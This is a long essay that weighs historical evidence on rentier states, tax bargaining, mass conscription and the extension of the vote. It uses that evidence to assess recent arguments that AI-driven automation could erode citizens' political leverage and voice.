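# Labor bargaining power and democratization: the historical evidence behind fears that AI erodes citizen voice

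## The argument that governments listen to people they need

Labor bargaining power is workers' ability to win concessions because others lose when they stop working. Historians and political scientists have long studied how far this power, along with rulers' need for ordinary people's taxes and military service, helps explain democracy. Much of their research is about why people who hold power would agree to share it. Since 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn on this research to argue that governments answer to ordinary people largely because they need them, and that AI could end that need, which would put political rights in danger.

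These writers fear for citizen voice, meaning the ability of ordinary people to influence what their government does through votes, protest or organization. The franchise, which is the right to vote and the set of people who hold it, is only part of citizen voice, so citizen voice can shrink while the franchise stays unchanged. They worry most about an AI-rich state, a hypothetical state that gets most of its output and revenue from AI systems rather than from human work.

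Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. States depend on their citizens for revenue, for armed force and for the work that keeps the economy and the administration going.
2. This dependence gives citizens leverage, because the state loses if they withhold what it needs.
3. Leverage led rulers to grant political rights, or keeps rulers from taking those rights back.
4. AI removes the dependence, by doing the work, generating the revenue and taking over much of the fighting and policing.
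5. Citizens lose their leverage, and their rights weaken.

The claim that AI will remove this dependence is a forecast about technology, but the claims that dependence gives people leverage and that leverage wins them rights are about history. If those historical claims are false, we can infer little about democracy from the forecast. Medieval kings depended on peasants to farm and to fight but gave them no vote, so dependence alone is not enough to produce political rights. People must also be able to withhold what the ruler needs, and the ruler must find making concessions easier than using force.

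### Three versions of the argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how a state might stop needing its citizens. They describe a slow loss of human influence in which AI systems replace people in one role after another, without anyone suddenly seizing power. On their account, institutions serve people partly because of explicit controls such as voting, and partly because institutions depend on human labor and thought to run. They suspect that for states, this dependence may matter more than the explicit controls. It is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

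The argument concerns governments' dependence on citizens in taxation, the security forces and the law. A government that lives on taxes from skilled work has reason to invest in skills, and would have less reason if it taxed AI profits instead. Soldiers and police restrain rulers because they can refuse orders, and because a government that badly mistreats the population they come from risks being left undefended. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance would help a government stop protests early. AI systems that draft and interpret rules could produce laws that citizens can hardly follow, let alone contest.

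Kulveit and colleagues rely on earlier scholars for the historical links. They take from Charles Tilly the claim that institutions became more inclusive and responsive because states relied on citizens for labor, taxes and soldiers. They cite Margaret Levi's work to support their point that even routine tax collection rests on widespread voluntary compliance, and Agustina Paglayan's for the idea that mass schooling was a response to the state's own needs. As a warning, they point to the rentier state, which Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani described in the 1980s. The government of such a state gets most of its income from abroad, for example from oil, and few of its people help to generate that income. Kulveit and colleagues do not test any of these claims. They also reject the most obvious remedy, paying citizens an income out of AI revenue, because it would give the state economic leverage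 over citizens just as they had lost their leverage over it.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue more bluntly in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and large companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labor would, they argue, remove the return on investing in people. The title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Much of the political science they cite, including work by Terry Karl and by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, is about that tendency.

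One of Drago and Laine's own sources complicates the fiscal half of their case. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog found that some oil-rich autocracies built generous welfare states because their rulers faced credible threats of revolt, even though the treasury did not need those citizens. Drago and Laine answer that rulers can take back what they concede under threat, and that AI will make threats easier to detect and armed uprisings easier to defeat. They may be right, but their argument then depends more on coercion than on revenue. The most important factor would be how far a government can automate surveillance and force, which the automation of most office work would not determine.

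Drago and Laine also describe a mechanism based on competition between states rather than bargaining. They draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which MacInnes and colleagues model states as able to choose only social structures that can survive this competition. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favored a small elite in chariots. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely. If modern rights have a similar origin, citizens enjoy them because countries with free and educated populations grew richer and stronger, whether or not citizens ever threatened to strike or withhold anything else.

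The competitive account is also central to von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of literature from political science, economics, international relations and security studies. Von Knebel grouped the explanations for democracy into clusters, examined the evidence for each, and then collected forecasts of what large-scale automation would do to the factors involved. The review keeps the causes of democracy's rise apart from the causes of its survival:

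| | Factors in von Knebel's review | Expected effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Economic development with growing equality | Growth continues, but inequality may rise |
| Rise | Need for large civilian armies | Falls as weapons become autonomous |
| Rise | Value of an educated workforce | Probably falls |
| Survival | Economic performance and innovation | Democracies may lose their edge |
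| Survival | Success in war | Motivated soldiers matter less |
| Survival | Better use of information in decisions | Autocracies may catch up |

This suggests two routes to autocracy. On the economic route, automation widens inequality and shrinks the middle class. The rich then stand to lose more from redistribution and need other people's labor less, so they have more reason to block redistribution and eventually to give up on democracy. Each time they block it, inequality worsens and they stand to lose even more from redistribution. On the military route, rulers no longer need large numbers of willing soldiers, and AI makes it easier to suppress or prevent a revolt. Von Knebel adds that elites might still provide basic services, as Gulf governments do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable.

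The review is a useful overview, but its conclusions deserve some caution. Von Knebel gives no search terms or rules for including studies, so the ranking of factors is one reader's judgment of a very large literature. The review also leaves out revolutions and covers only transitions that regime leaders started or helped along, so it will tend to find reasons why sharing power suited elites.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main driver of democratization, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson place that fear at the center of their theory. Von Knebel's evidence is largely that countries with many privately owned guns are not more democratic. Crowds and strikes can frighten a government without guns, so this leaves the question fairly open. The part of the review closest to labor bargaining power concerns the value of educated workers. Von Knebel concedes there that the gains from schooling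 took decades to arrive and spread across the whole economy, so no single factory owner had much reason to pay for it. Industry's overall need for skilled workers therefore does not explain why particular employers would have supported reforms in those workers' favor.

### How near an AI-rich state is

No AI-rich state exists yet. Kulveit and colleagues say that around 60% of US output goes to labor, as it has for over a century. Drago and Laine report that in 2022, corporate taxes of every kind made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. They suggest watching this figure. In their view, the process they fear is well under way when the revenue of rich countries starts to look like that of Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% from oil.

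AI abilities are changing much faster than these shares. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid remote work AI can do from start to finish. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, had reached 16.1%, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

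Part of the rise may come from how testers run the systems. 新智元 reported that for the July round, the testers had added a second AI agent to inspect the work and send it back for correction. They also allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Even so, a rise from one project in forty to about one in six within nine months is very large.

However, Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labor and projects that require interaction with other people, so the jump in their index has almost no bearing on soldiers, police officers or nurses. Completing a commissioned project is also not the same as holding a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. The forecast that states will stop needing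 human work has gained some support since 2025, at least for work at a computer, but these results give no comparable support to the forecast that states will stop needing human soldiers.

### What the history would have to show

The AI argument often merges the questions of why democracies arise, why they survive, and how well they respond to their citizens, though the answers could easily differ. Suppose a government extended the vote because it needed soldiers. If that need were all that kept the vote in place, the vote should be at risk soon after the war ends and the soldiers go home. Von Knebel raises this difficulty and looks for separate causes of survival, mainly in the advantages that democracies have had over their rivals. Democracies may also survive because people can use their votes to defend the right to vote, and because parties, courts and officials acquire their own reasons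 to keep elections going.

Democratic survival may have more than one cause. Boese and colleagues, whose work von Knebel cites, found that economic development makes a democracy less likely to start sliding toward autocracy but does not protect it once the slide has begun. Whether a government responds to its citizens is a separate question, since a monarchy can provide good hospitals without holding an election and an elected government can ignore most of what its voters want. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with the second possibility, in which people keep voting but lose influence over the real decisions. Evidence about why nineteenth-century elites extended the vote has little direct bearing on that concern.

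Evidence on why democracies arise does not show whether they will last or whom they will serve. Much of the history behind the AI argument is about how democracies arise. Taken at face value, that history bears most directly on countries that are still autocracies, whose people might lose a means that others once used to win rights. For established democracies, the argument needs evidence that governments' continued dependence on their people keeps rights in place.

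A historical case can also resemble an AI-rich state without sharing the condition that produced its outcome, so a useful comparison has to identify that condition and check whether an AI-rich state would share it. Explanations of the Gulf oil monarchies emphasize different conditions. Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, emphasize that the government has money without having to raise it from its people. An AI-rich state that lived on payments from a few companies might well share that condition. Von Knebel, following the political scientist Carles Boix, emphasizes that oil wealth cannot leave the country, so its owners cannot escape taxation and have more to fear from voters. Whether an AI-rich state would share this second condition depends on how easily the owners of AI could move their wealth abroad. A data center is hard to move, but a company can copy a trained model to another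 country in hours. If the wealth proved mobile, its owners would have less to fear from voters than the owners of oil wells do and, on Boix's account, less reason to oppose democracy.

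## States that live on rents instead of taxes

Rulers who want taxes have to collect them from people who may be able to avoid paying. Charles Tilly argued, as did Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien, that rulers in early modern Europe therefore had to bargain with taxpayers, giving them a say in government in return for revenue. As Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) summarize the argument in *The Political Resource Curse*, the taxpayers who matter most are those who can move a business abroad or off the books, and representative institutions make the ruler's promises to them believable.

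Rentier state theory makes the converse argument that a government with enough income from sources other than taxes has no need to bargain. Rent means income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. Oil that is cheap to pump and sells at the world price earns a large rent for whoever controls the well. In 1970 Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". According to *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001), scholars widely credit Mahdavy with giving the term its current meaning. External rent, meaning rent that foreigners pay, can also come from sources other than oil, such as the ships passing through Egypt's Suez Canal.

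Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, tightened the definition to four conditions:

1. Rents predominate in the economy, since every economy has some.
2. The rents come from abroad.
3. Only a few people generate them, while the majority distribute or use them.
4. The government is the main recipient.

The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions. Oil brought in more than 90% of budget revenue and at least 95% of export earnings. The oil sector employed no more than 2 to 3% of the labor force but produced 60 to 80% of GDP.

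Beblawi considered it crucial that the rent come from abroad. Landlords can collect rent from their compatriots only if those compatriots first earn the money, so domestic rent just moves income around within a productive economy. Oil sales to foreign buyers, however, can support a whole country that produces little else. In a chapter of *The Rentier State* (1987), a collection he edited with Beblawi, Luciani drew a related contrast between production states, which depend on taxing the domestic economy, and allocation states, which mainly distribute income from abroad.

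Beblawi thought that people who paid virtually no taxes would demand much less political participation. But John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxation had ever led people in the Middle East to demand accountable government. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. If Waterbury was right, low taxes cannot be the main reason the region's oil states stayed autocratic.

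### Whether oil keeps countries autocratic

Studies of the Middle East alone could not settle the matter, because nearly all of its governments were authoritarian, with or without oil. Ross therefore compared 113 states around the world between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). The statistical model was, in outline:

democracy = a + b₁(oil) + b₂(other minerals) + b₃(log of income per person) + b₄(Muslim share of population) + b₅(OECD membership) + b₆(earlier democracy) + year effects

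Oil here means fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. Ross measured oil, minerals, income and earlier democracy five years before the outcome, to make it more likely that the causes came first. The estimate for b₁ was −0.0346, so each extra percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. In Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, that implies a score roughly 1.5 points lower than with no fuel exports. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits Beblawi's conditions, because farming employs many people and its export earnings go mostly to private sellers.

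Ross then looked for the mechanism. If oil hinders democracy by keeping taxes low, adding a measure of taxation to the model should shrink oil's estimated effect. The same reasoning applies to government spending, which can buy off discontent, and to repression.

| Suspected mechanism | Measure added to the model | Change in oil's estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taxation | Share of revenue from personal, corporate and sales taxes | 17% smaller |
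| Spending | Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7% smaller |
| Repression | Military spending as a share of national income | 6% smaller |
| Repression | Soldiers as a share of the labor force | 7% larger |

These changes are small. Even taxation accounts for only about a sixth of the effect, and its link with democracy faded when Ross measured taxes two or three years earlier instead of one. Ross called the tests of mechanisms suggestive rather than conclusive.

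A fourth mechanism is more closely related to labor bargaining power. In one version of modernization theory, growth leads to democracy because it moves people into specialized jobs, where they learn to think for themselves and gain skills that give them more bargaining power with elites. Oil can make a country rich without moving many people into such jobs. Ross found that industrial employment was associated with more democracy, but found only weak evidence that oil reduced industrial employment. School enrollment, life expectancy and urbanization made no significant difference.

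Ross reported a weakness in the main result in a footnote. Oil countries may differ from others in ways that no one has measured. Saudi Arabia, for example, might well have remained a monarchy without oil. Researchers can address this with country fixed effects, which give each country its own constant in the equation. The constant absorbs everything about the country that does not change over time, such as its geography or colonial past. In effect, the model then compares Venezuela with itself in years of higher and lower oil income. When Ross tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

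In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used this method to challenge the theory, with data going back to 1800. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarianism, and many of their models pointed to a "resource blessing". When they examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one, only eight fit the theory's prediction of less democracy when resource income was higher.

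*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reanalyzed the same data and objected that most of those two centuries were largely irrelevant to the theory. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

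The timing of democratic transitions fits the nationalization explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7% for countries without significant oil, 1.6% for oil producers, and 0.7% for major producers, those with more than $500 of oil income per person. The difference after 1980 remained with country fixed effects. Oil producers as a group became somewhat more democratic in these years, but largely missed the wave of democratization in other autocracies. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove that nationalization was the cause, and the size of the effect they find depends heavily on the year they choose for the break. In their estimates, a large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break falls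 in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it falls in 1984.

The best later check, Lall's *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, supports them. Autocracies publish fewer statistics, Lall noted, so researchers who discard incomplete records end up with too many democracies in their samples. Haber and Menaldo's main analysis had lost 33 oil-producing autocracies this way, including every major producer that had never democratized. Lall filled each gap with several plausible values, estimated from the rest of the data, and pooled the results. Ross's original estimate shrank to about a fifth of its size and the resource blessing disappeared, but the harmful effect after 1980 remained.

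The evidence that oil endangers existing democracies is much weaker. Using data on 166 countries, Wiens and colleagues found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to democratize but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Lall found that oil did destabilize democracies after 1980. But in another dataset that Lall reanalyzed, the effect was not significant in countries with incomes above $5,000 per person. Few democracies outside the OECD are rich in oil, as Ross (2013) points out in the review *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, so no one can say much about them with confidence.

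The evidence so far concerns oil and only indirectly tests the claim that paying taxes makes people demand more of their government. Experiments can test that claim directly. Ross's review describes one in which Laura Paler compared a "taxation" treatment with a "windfall" treatment in Indonesia's Blora district. The taxation treatment led people to monitor public officials more closely, but the windfall treatment did not. This supports the first step of the tax-bargaining argument, but closer monitoring of local officials does not show that taxpayers can win the vote from a ruler who does not want to grant it.

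### What Norway and the Gulf states have in common with an AI-rich state

Norway's experience suggests that an established democracy can survive large oil rents. Wiens and colleagues group Norway with Canada, Britain and the United States, which had all established democratic institutions before they discovered huge oil reserves. Their citizens could already monitor what the government did with the money. But Norway is a poor model for an AI-rich state in which most people's work has lost its value, because it never depended on oil as much as the Gulf monarchies did. In 1995 its fuel exports came to about 13% of GDP, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and most Norwegians went on working in an economy that needed them.

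Gulf rulers shared wealth with their citizens without sharing power. Beblawi traces the practice to Kuwait, where in the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim had the state buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to market value. Gulf governments later provided education, health care and other services free or very cheaply, and Beblawi judged these services "usually adequate, sometimes excellent". Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. Citizenship also became a source of income, because foreigners needed a local sponsor to practice a trade, and the sponsor took a share of the proceeds.

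Scholars took up the rentier state partly because the Gulf monarchies were rich but undemocratic, whereas countries usually become more democratic as incomes rise. The monarchies' lack of democracy would not have been puzzling if most of their citizens had been destitute. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because states that live on oil have no incentive to look after their people. This is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

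The error matters because it leads people to worry about the wrong danger. A government that does not need its people's taxes may still treat them well, either because it fears revolt, as Eibl and Hertog found, or to buy loyalty, as Beblawi thought. But its citizens lack a way to insist on good treatment. If AI-rich states followed the Gulf pattern, their citizens could be comfortable and have almost no voice, and statistics on income or health would do little to reveal the problem.

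### Whether AI wealth would work like oil wealth

Beblawi's condition about producers is the one most likely to apply to an AI-rich state, because few people there would generate its wealth.

Only countries that export AI services would receive rent from abroad. Irwin and colleagues note that the leading AI companies are concentrated in a few rich countries, mainly the United States and China. Most other countries would pay the rent. Their governments could lose income tax as jobs disappeared, without gaining anything like oil revenue, and might need their remaining taxpayers more than before.

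However, AI could also make it less important that rent come from abroad. Beblawi included this condition because domestic rent implied a productive sector, which in 1987 implied a large number of workers. If machines did most of the producing, a country could have a thriving domestic economy without needing most of its people to work. Full automation would then give the state income that does not depend on its citizens' labor, as foreign oil buyers did in the Gulf. AI companies would still depend on customers who earned their money by working if automation were only partial, so the state would not gain the same independence.

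The condition that the government receives the rent is not met for now, because private companies take the profits from AI. This could be the most important difference from oil, if Andersen and Ross are right that oil held back democracy only after governments took the rents from private companies. If so, AI today resembles oil in the 1950s, except that the oil companies were foreign to the countries where they drilled, while the leading AI companies are based in the countries that would become AI-rich. Beblawi expected that whoever controlled a large rent would either gain political power through it or tempt the political elite to take it over, either of which would be bad for citizen voice.

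A government could collect rents from AI by nationalizing AI companies or taxing them heavily. The history of oil gives some reason to be wary of nationalization. Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, whose work Ross reviews, studied five oil-producing countries of the former Soviet Union and concluded that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. If AI works the same way, a government that took over AI companies to share their profits with everyone could become much less dependent on its citizens.

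### Taxing AI

Taxation would leave the companies in private hands, and the government would still have to bargain, though only with a few taxpayers who had unusual leverage. Irwin and colleagues note that multinationals already avoid tax by transferring ownership of their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, which no one can do with an oil well. According to the tax-bargaining theory, such taxpayers should be able to obtain a say in government, but the theory does not imply that they would use it on behalf of everyone else. Kuwait and Qatar offer a partial precedent for accountability to only a few. Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that the discovery of oil made their governments less accountable to the traditional merchants, a small commercial class.

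The fiscal pressure to tax AI could be strong, because taxes on labor are the largest source of government revenue, according to Irwin and colleagues. They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labor, as a share of GDP:

maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε governs how the taxable labor base responds. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP if labor receives 60% of income, and about 18% if labor's share falls to 20%.

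To replace some of this revenue, Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a tax on the small units of text that language models read and write. At a 10% rate, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it billed. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so sales of AI services between businesses would be exempt. Each country would tax the use of models within its borders, wherever the company runs them, so countries that import AI would get revenue too. Cloud companies, which run many of the models, would check the token counts. The proposal has not solved how to handle models that users run on their own machines.

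A token tax might help keep governments solvent, but it is less clear that it would keep them responsive to citizens. Irwin and colleagues share the fear that governments living on AI revenue would neglect their citizens, yet a successful token tax would make governments more dependent on that revenue. Millions of users might pay part of the tax through higher prices, but this would give them leverage only if they had income of their own. People who had lost their wages would pay it out of government benefits, and a government loses little when people withhold money it has just given them.

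## Mass armies, taxes on the rich and the vote

Governments have needed people to fight as well as to pay taxes. Several writers on AI cite the mass armies of the two world wars as evidence that this need led governments to treat ordinary people better, but they tend not to separate two claims. One is that mass mobilization, in which a large share of the population serves in the military during a war, led governments to tax the rich heavily. The other is that rulers granted the vote to get willing soldiers. The evidence for the claim about taxes is much stronger, but the claim about votes matters more for citizen voice.

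### Why wars raised taxes on the rich

In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage compared countries that fought in the First World War with countries that stayed out. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), they studied inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000. They combined this work in a 2015 presentation and a 2016 book, both titled *Taxing the Rich* and covering 20 countries from 1800 to 2013.

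Their explanation rests on fairness. In the book's opening chapter, *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, they describe three common views of a fair tax. Some people think everyone should pay the same rate. Others think the rich should pay a higher rate because they miss each dollar less. The "compensatory" view is that the rich should pay more when the state has favored them in some other way. Scheve and Stasavage think that very high taxes on the rich have depended on compensatory arguments, which are unusually persuasive in a mass war:

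1. The state drafts people to fight but does not draft wealth.
2. The rich are more likely to escape the draft, because they tend to be older and find it easier to get exemptions.
3. Owners of capital profit from wartime demand for what their companies make.
4. The state is therefore treating its citizens unequally, and it cannot easily stop, because it needs both the soldiers and the goods.
5. Taxing the rich more heavily makes up for some of this inequality.

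Britain's Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917, but the government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July.

Scheve and Stasavage measured the top statutory rate, which is the rate on income in the highest bracket. The legal scholar Daniel Hemel quotes the book's averages for the First World War in his review, *Taxation as Compensation*. In countries that mobilized, the average top rate of income tax rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In countries that did not, it rose from 10% to 17%. In Britain, taxes rose more steeply for people with high incomes. Figures in the 2015 presentation show that someone with £10,000 a year paid 8% of it in taxes of all kinds in 1913 and 42.5% in 1918, while the share for someone with £100 a year rose from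 5.4% to 9.9%.

To separate the effect of war from the effect of the franchise, Scheve and Stasavage estimated a model that was, in outline:

top tax rate = a + b₁(universal male suffrage) + b₂(mass mobilization) + country effects + period effects

They used data at five-year intervals and measured suffrage and mobilization one interval before the tax rate. Mobilization raised the top rate by about 17 percentage points. The estimate for suffrage was 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 6, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. When they replaced the country effects with each country's previous tax rate, mobilization raised the top rate by about 15 points and suffrage had a small negative effect. The results for inheritance taxes were similar.

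Other comparisons also don't show that widening the franchise was enough to raise top tax rates. In 1900, countries with universal male suffrage had lower top rates on average than countries without it. But Hemel points out that the book leaves out women's suffrage, which other researchers have linked to progressive economic policies.

Democracy alone did not produce high taxes on the rich, but it may have led countries to raise those taxes more when they mobilized for war. In one version of the model, mobilization raised top rates by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point elsewhere. In another version, the gap was much smaller and not statistically significant.

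### Fairness or bargaining power

Hemel accepts that mass war raised taxes on the rich but doubts that fairness was the main reason. The rich could supply capital but not an army, and the military technology of the time made young men's bodies unusually valuable. Perhaps the poor and the middle class had a military version of labor bargaining power, which let them demand more in return for what the state needed most, and politicians presented the bargain as fairness.

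If bargaining power was decisive in winning past taxes on the rich, citizens whom an AI-rich state did not need would struggle to win heavy taxes on the owners of AI. If fairness was decisive, they might still succeed, provided they kept the vote and could persuade each other that the state had favored those owners.

The historical evidence does not settle whether fairness arguments or bargaining power led to higher taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage classified arguments about tax fairness in the British Parliament and found that the share that were compensatory rose from under 6% before the war to 62% during it. But people in a strong bargaining position also give reasons for what they want, so this change in rhetoric is compatible with either explanation.

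Using data on up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) argue in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. This gives some support to an explanation based on power, since a good argument for taxing the rich was apparently not enough where they could resist.

The timing of high top tax rates is hard to explain by either bargaining power or fairness. Britain's top rate peaked in 1920 and 1921, after the First World War had ended. The top US rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War armistice. By then the government no longer needed a mass army on the scale of the Second World War, so bargaining power should have faded. Fairness does not explain the high rates well either, because many of the men who paid them in the 1960s had fought in the Second World War. Inertia is a plausible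 explanation, but as Hemel notes, the book does little to test it.

### Votes in exchange for fighting

The idea that armies created democracy is old. Max Weber called the basis of democratization "purely military", because rulers who needed ordinary men to fight had to give them arms and, with them, political power. It is hard to explain why a ruler would keep such a bargain once the war was over.

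Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, built a model to answer this question. In the model, a rich elite governs and drafts everyone else. It can force men into uniform but cannot observe them well enough to make them fight hard, so it has to offer them something. Promising them a share of its income, paid through taxes, would be cheaper than giving them the vote. But soldiers do not believe this promise, because the elite will have little reason to keep paying during a long peace. Granting them the vote solves this problem, since they can then set the taxes themselves.

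The elite could also break a promise to grant the vote after the war. In the model it keeps the promise because another war is fairly likely in the years just after the first, and cheated citizens would not fight hard in it. The elite therefore gives up power while it still needs soldiers, and the voters are already in charge by the time a more stable peace arrives.

If fighting is costly enough for the soldiers, what they get depends on how much the elite would lose in a defeat:

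| Elite's loss from defeat | What the elite offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Nothing | It accepts the risk of conquest |
| Intermediate | The vote | Democracy |
| Very large | Redistribution | Autocracy with a welfare state |

An elite with a great deal to lose in a war does not have to grant the vote, because it fears the next war so much that soldiers can trust it to keep paying them even in peacetime.

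The main evidence for the theory is the timing of suffrage laws. Ticchi and Vindigni date universal suffrage, for women as well as men, to 1915 in Denmark and Norway, 1918 in Austria and Sweden, 1919 in Germany and the Netherlands, and 1946 in France and Italy. These dates all fall during or just after a world war. But Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands were neutral in the First World War, so they had no returning combat troops to reward, though they may have feared invasion. Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that women won the vote partly in return for war work, such as replacing men in the factories, which is closer to an explanation based on labor bargaining power.

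Britain fits the theory less well. A series of peacetime reforms had given a large share of British men the vote by the end of the nineteenth century, but Britain did not introduce conscription until 1916. The need for conscripts may help explain why Parliament removed the remaining restrictions on men's voting in 1918, but it cannot explain the earlier reforms.

Many autocracies have also conscripted huge armies without becoming democratic. Russia drafted soldiers under both the tsars and the Communists, and China has had universal conscription since 1953. Ticchi and Vindigni focus on Prussia and the German Empire it later dominated. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, its rulers abolished serfdom and built a conscript army. Under Bismarck, Germany introduced sickness and accident insurance, then pensions. All men could vote in national elections from 1871, but Prussia's elite kept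 most of the power.

Ticchi and Vindigni explain the German case by the severity of the threat. Because Germany lay in the middle of Europe without natural borders, its rulers had so much to lose that soldiers could trust them to keep paying for welfare. This may be right, but France became a democracy even though it had just lost a war to Germany when it founded the Third Republic. Without an independent measure of how much each elite stood to lose, the theory can fit almost any outcome.

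Wars since 1945 offer little support for the idea that war generally promotes democracy. In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) compared countries involved in 135 conflicts since 1948 with countries at peace. Ten years after a conflict began, democracy scores were 13% lower in the countries involved. The decline came from civil wars, while wars between states had no such effect. Few of these conflicts resembled the world wars, so the study does not refute a theory about mass armies, but it suggests that governments now often use war as an opportunity to weaken their opponents.

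### How technology made and unmade the mass army

If mass armies gave citizens more bargaining power, it matters why they appeared and whether they could return. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) attributes their rise mainly to the railway. Earlier armies lived largely off the land they marched through. Napoleon's troops had to move quickly partly because they would soon have eaten everything nearby, and an army of millions would have starved. Trains could carry enough men, food and ammunition for an army that size, and the telegraph let commanders control it.

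Onorato and colleagues tested this with data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, covering 443 observations of a country at war in a given year. They looked for changes after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, and after 1970, when effective cruise missiles were becoming available. After 1859, wartime armies averaged about 2 million more men, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, that share fell by 2 points, roughly to its level before the railways. They found no comparable jump after the French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with inventing the nation in arms.

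The evidence on the decline of mass armies is weaker than the evidence on their rise. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and Onorato and colleagues get similar results when they replace cruise missiles with nuclear weapons in their model, so it is hard to say which weapon made the difference. The general explanation is still plausible, because a state that can hit distant targets precisely has less use for millions of infantrymen.

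Von Knebel cites this study to support the claim that leaders granted political rights in order to raise armies. But the relevant finding is only that democracies at war put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population under arms than other states did. This suggests that political rights may help a country mobilize, but not that rulers granted them for that purpose.

### What happened after conscription ended

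The decline of the mass army is a rough historical test of whether political rights lasted because governments needed soldiers. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, so both governments stopped depending on their citizens in one important way.

Taxes on the rich later fell. Scheve and Stasavage argue that this was bound to happen eventually, because memories of wartime sacrifice faded and supporters of high taxes had less persuasive arguments. They do not claim to explain the exact timing. The top US rate, for example, dropped to 70% just as the country was sending more troops to Vietnam, well before the draft ended.

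Neither country took the vote away from people after it stopped drafting them. Britain lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after conscription ended. Governments also kept spending on their citizens. In the countries that Scheve and Stasavage studied, average tax revenue rose from 20% of GDP in 1950 to 43% by the end of the century, even as top tax rates fell. Andersen and Ross found that democracy also spread faster after 1980 among autocracies without significant oil.

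This is good evidence against the idea that the vote disappears once a government stops needing mass armies. It also fits Ticchi and Vindigni's distinction between a promise of money, which rulers can break, and a transfer of power, which is much harder to reverse because people can use their votes to defend it.

The end of mass armies in Britain and the United States does not show that rights would survive in an AI-rich state, because both countries still needed people to work and pay taxes, and a general strike would have been as damaging as ever. Perhaps one remaining form of dependence on citizens is enough to protect the vote. An AI-rich state could lose several at once, which no country in these studies has done.

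Autonomous weapons would further reduce the need for soldiers, but citizens of countries that already rely on small volunteer forces have little wartime leverage left to lose. Their governments can pay the few people they need without offering political concessions to everyone else. The effect could be larger in countries that still expect to fight with mass armies. Ukraine has used drones on a vast scale against Russia, but it still needed more soldiers in 2024, when it lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25.

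## Why elites share power: revolt, strikes and the cost of redistribution

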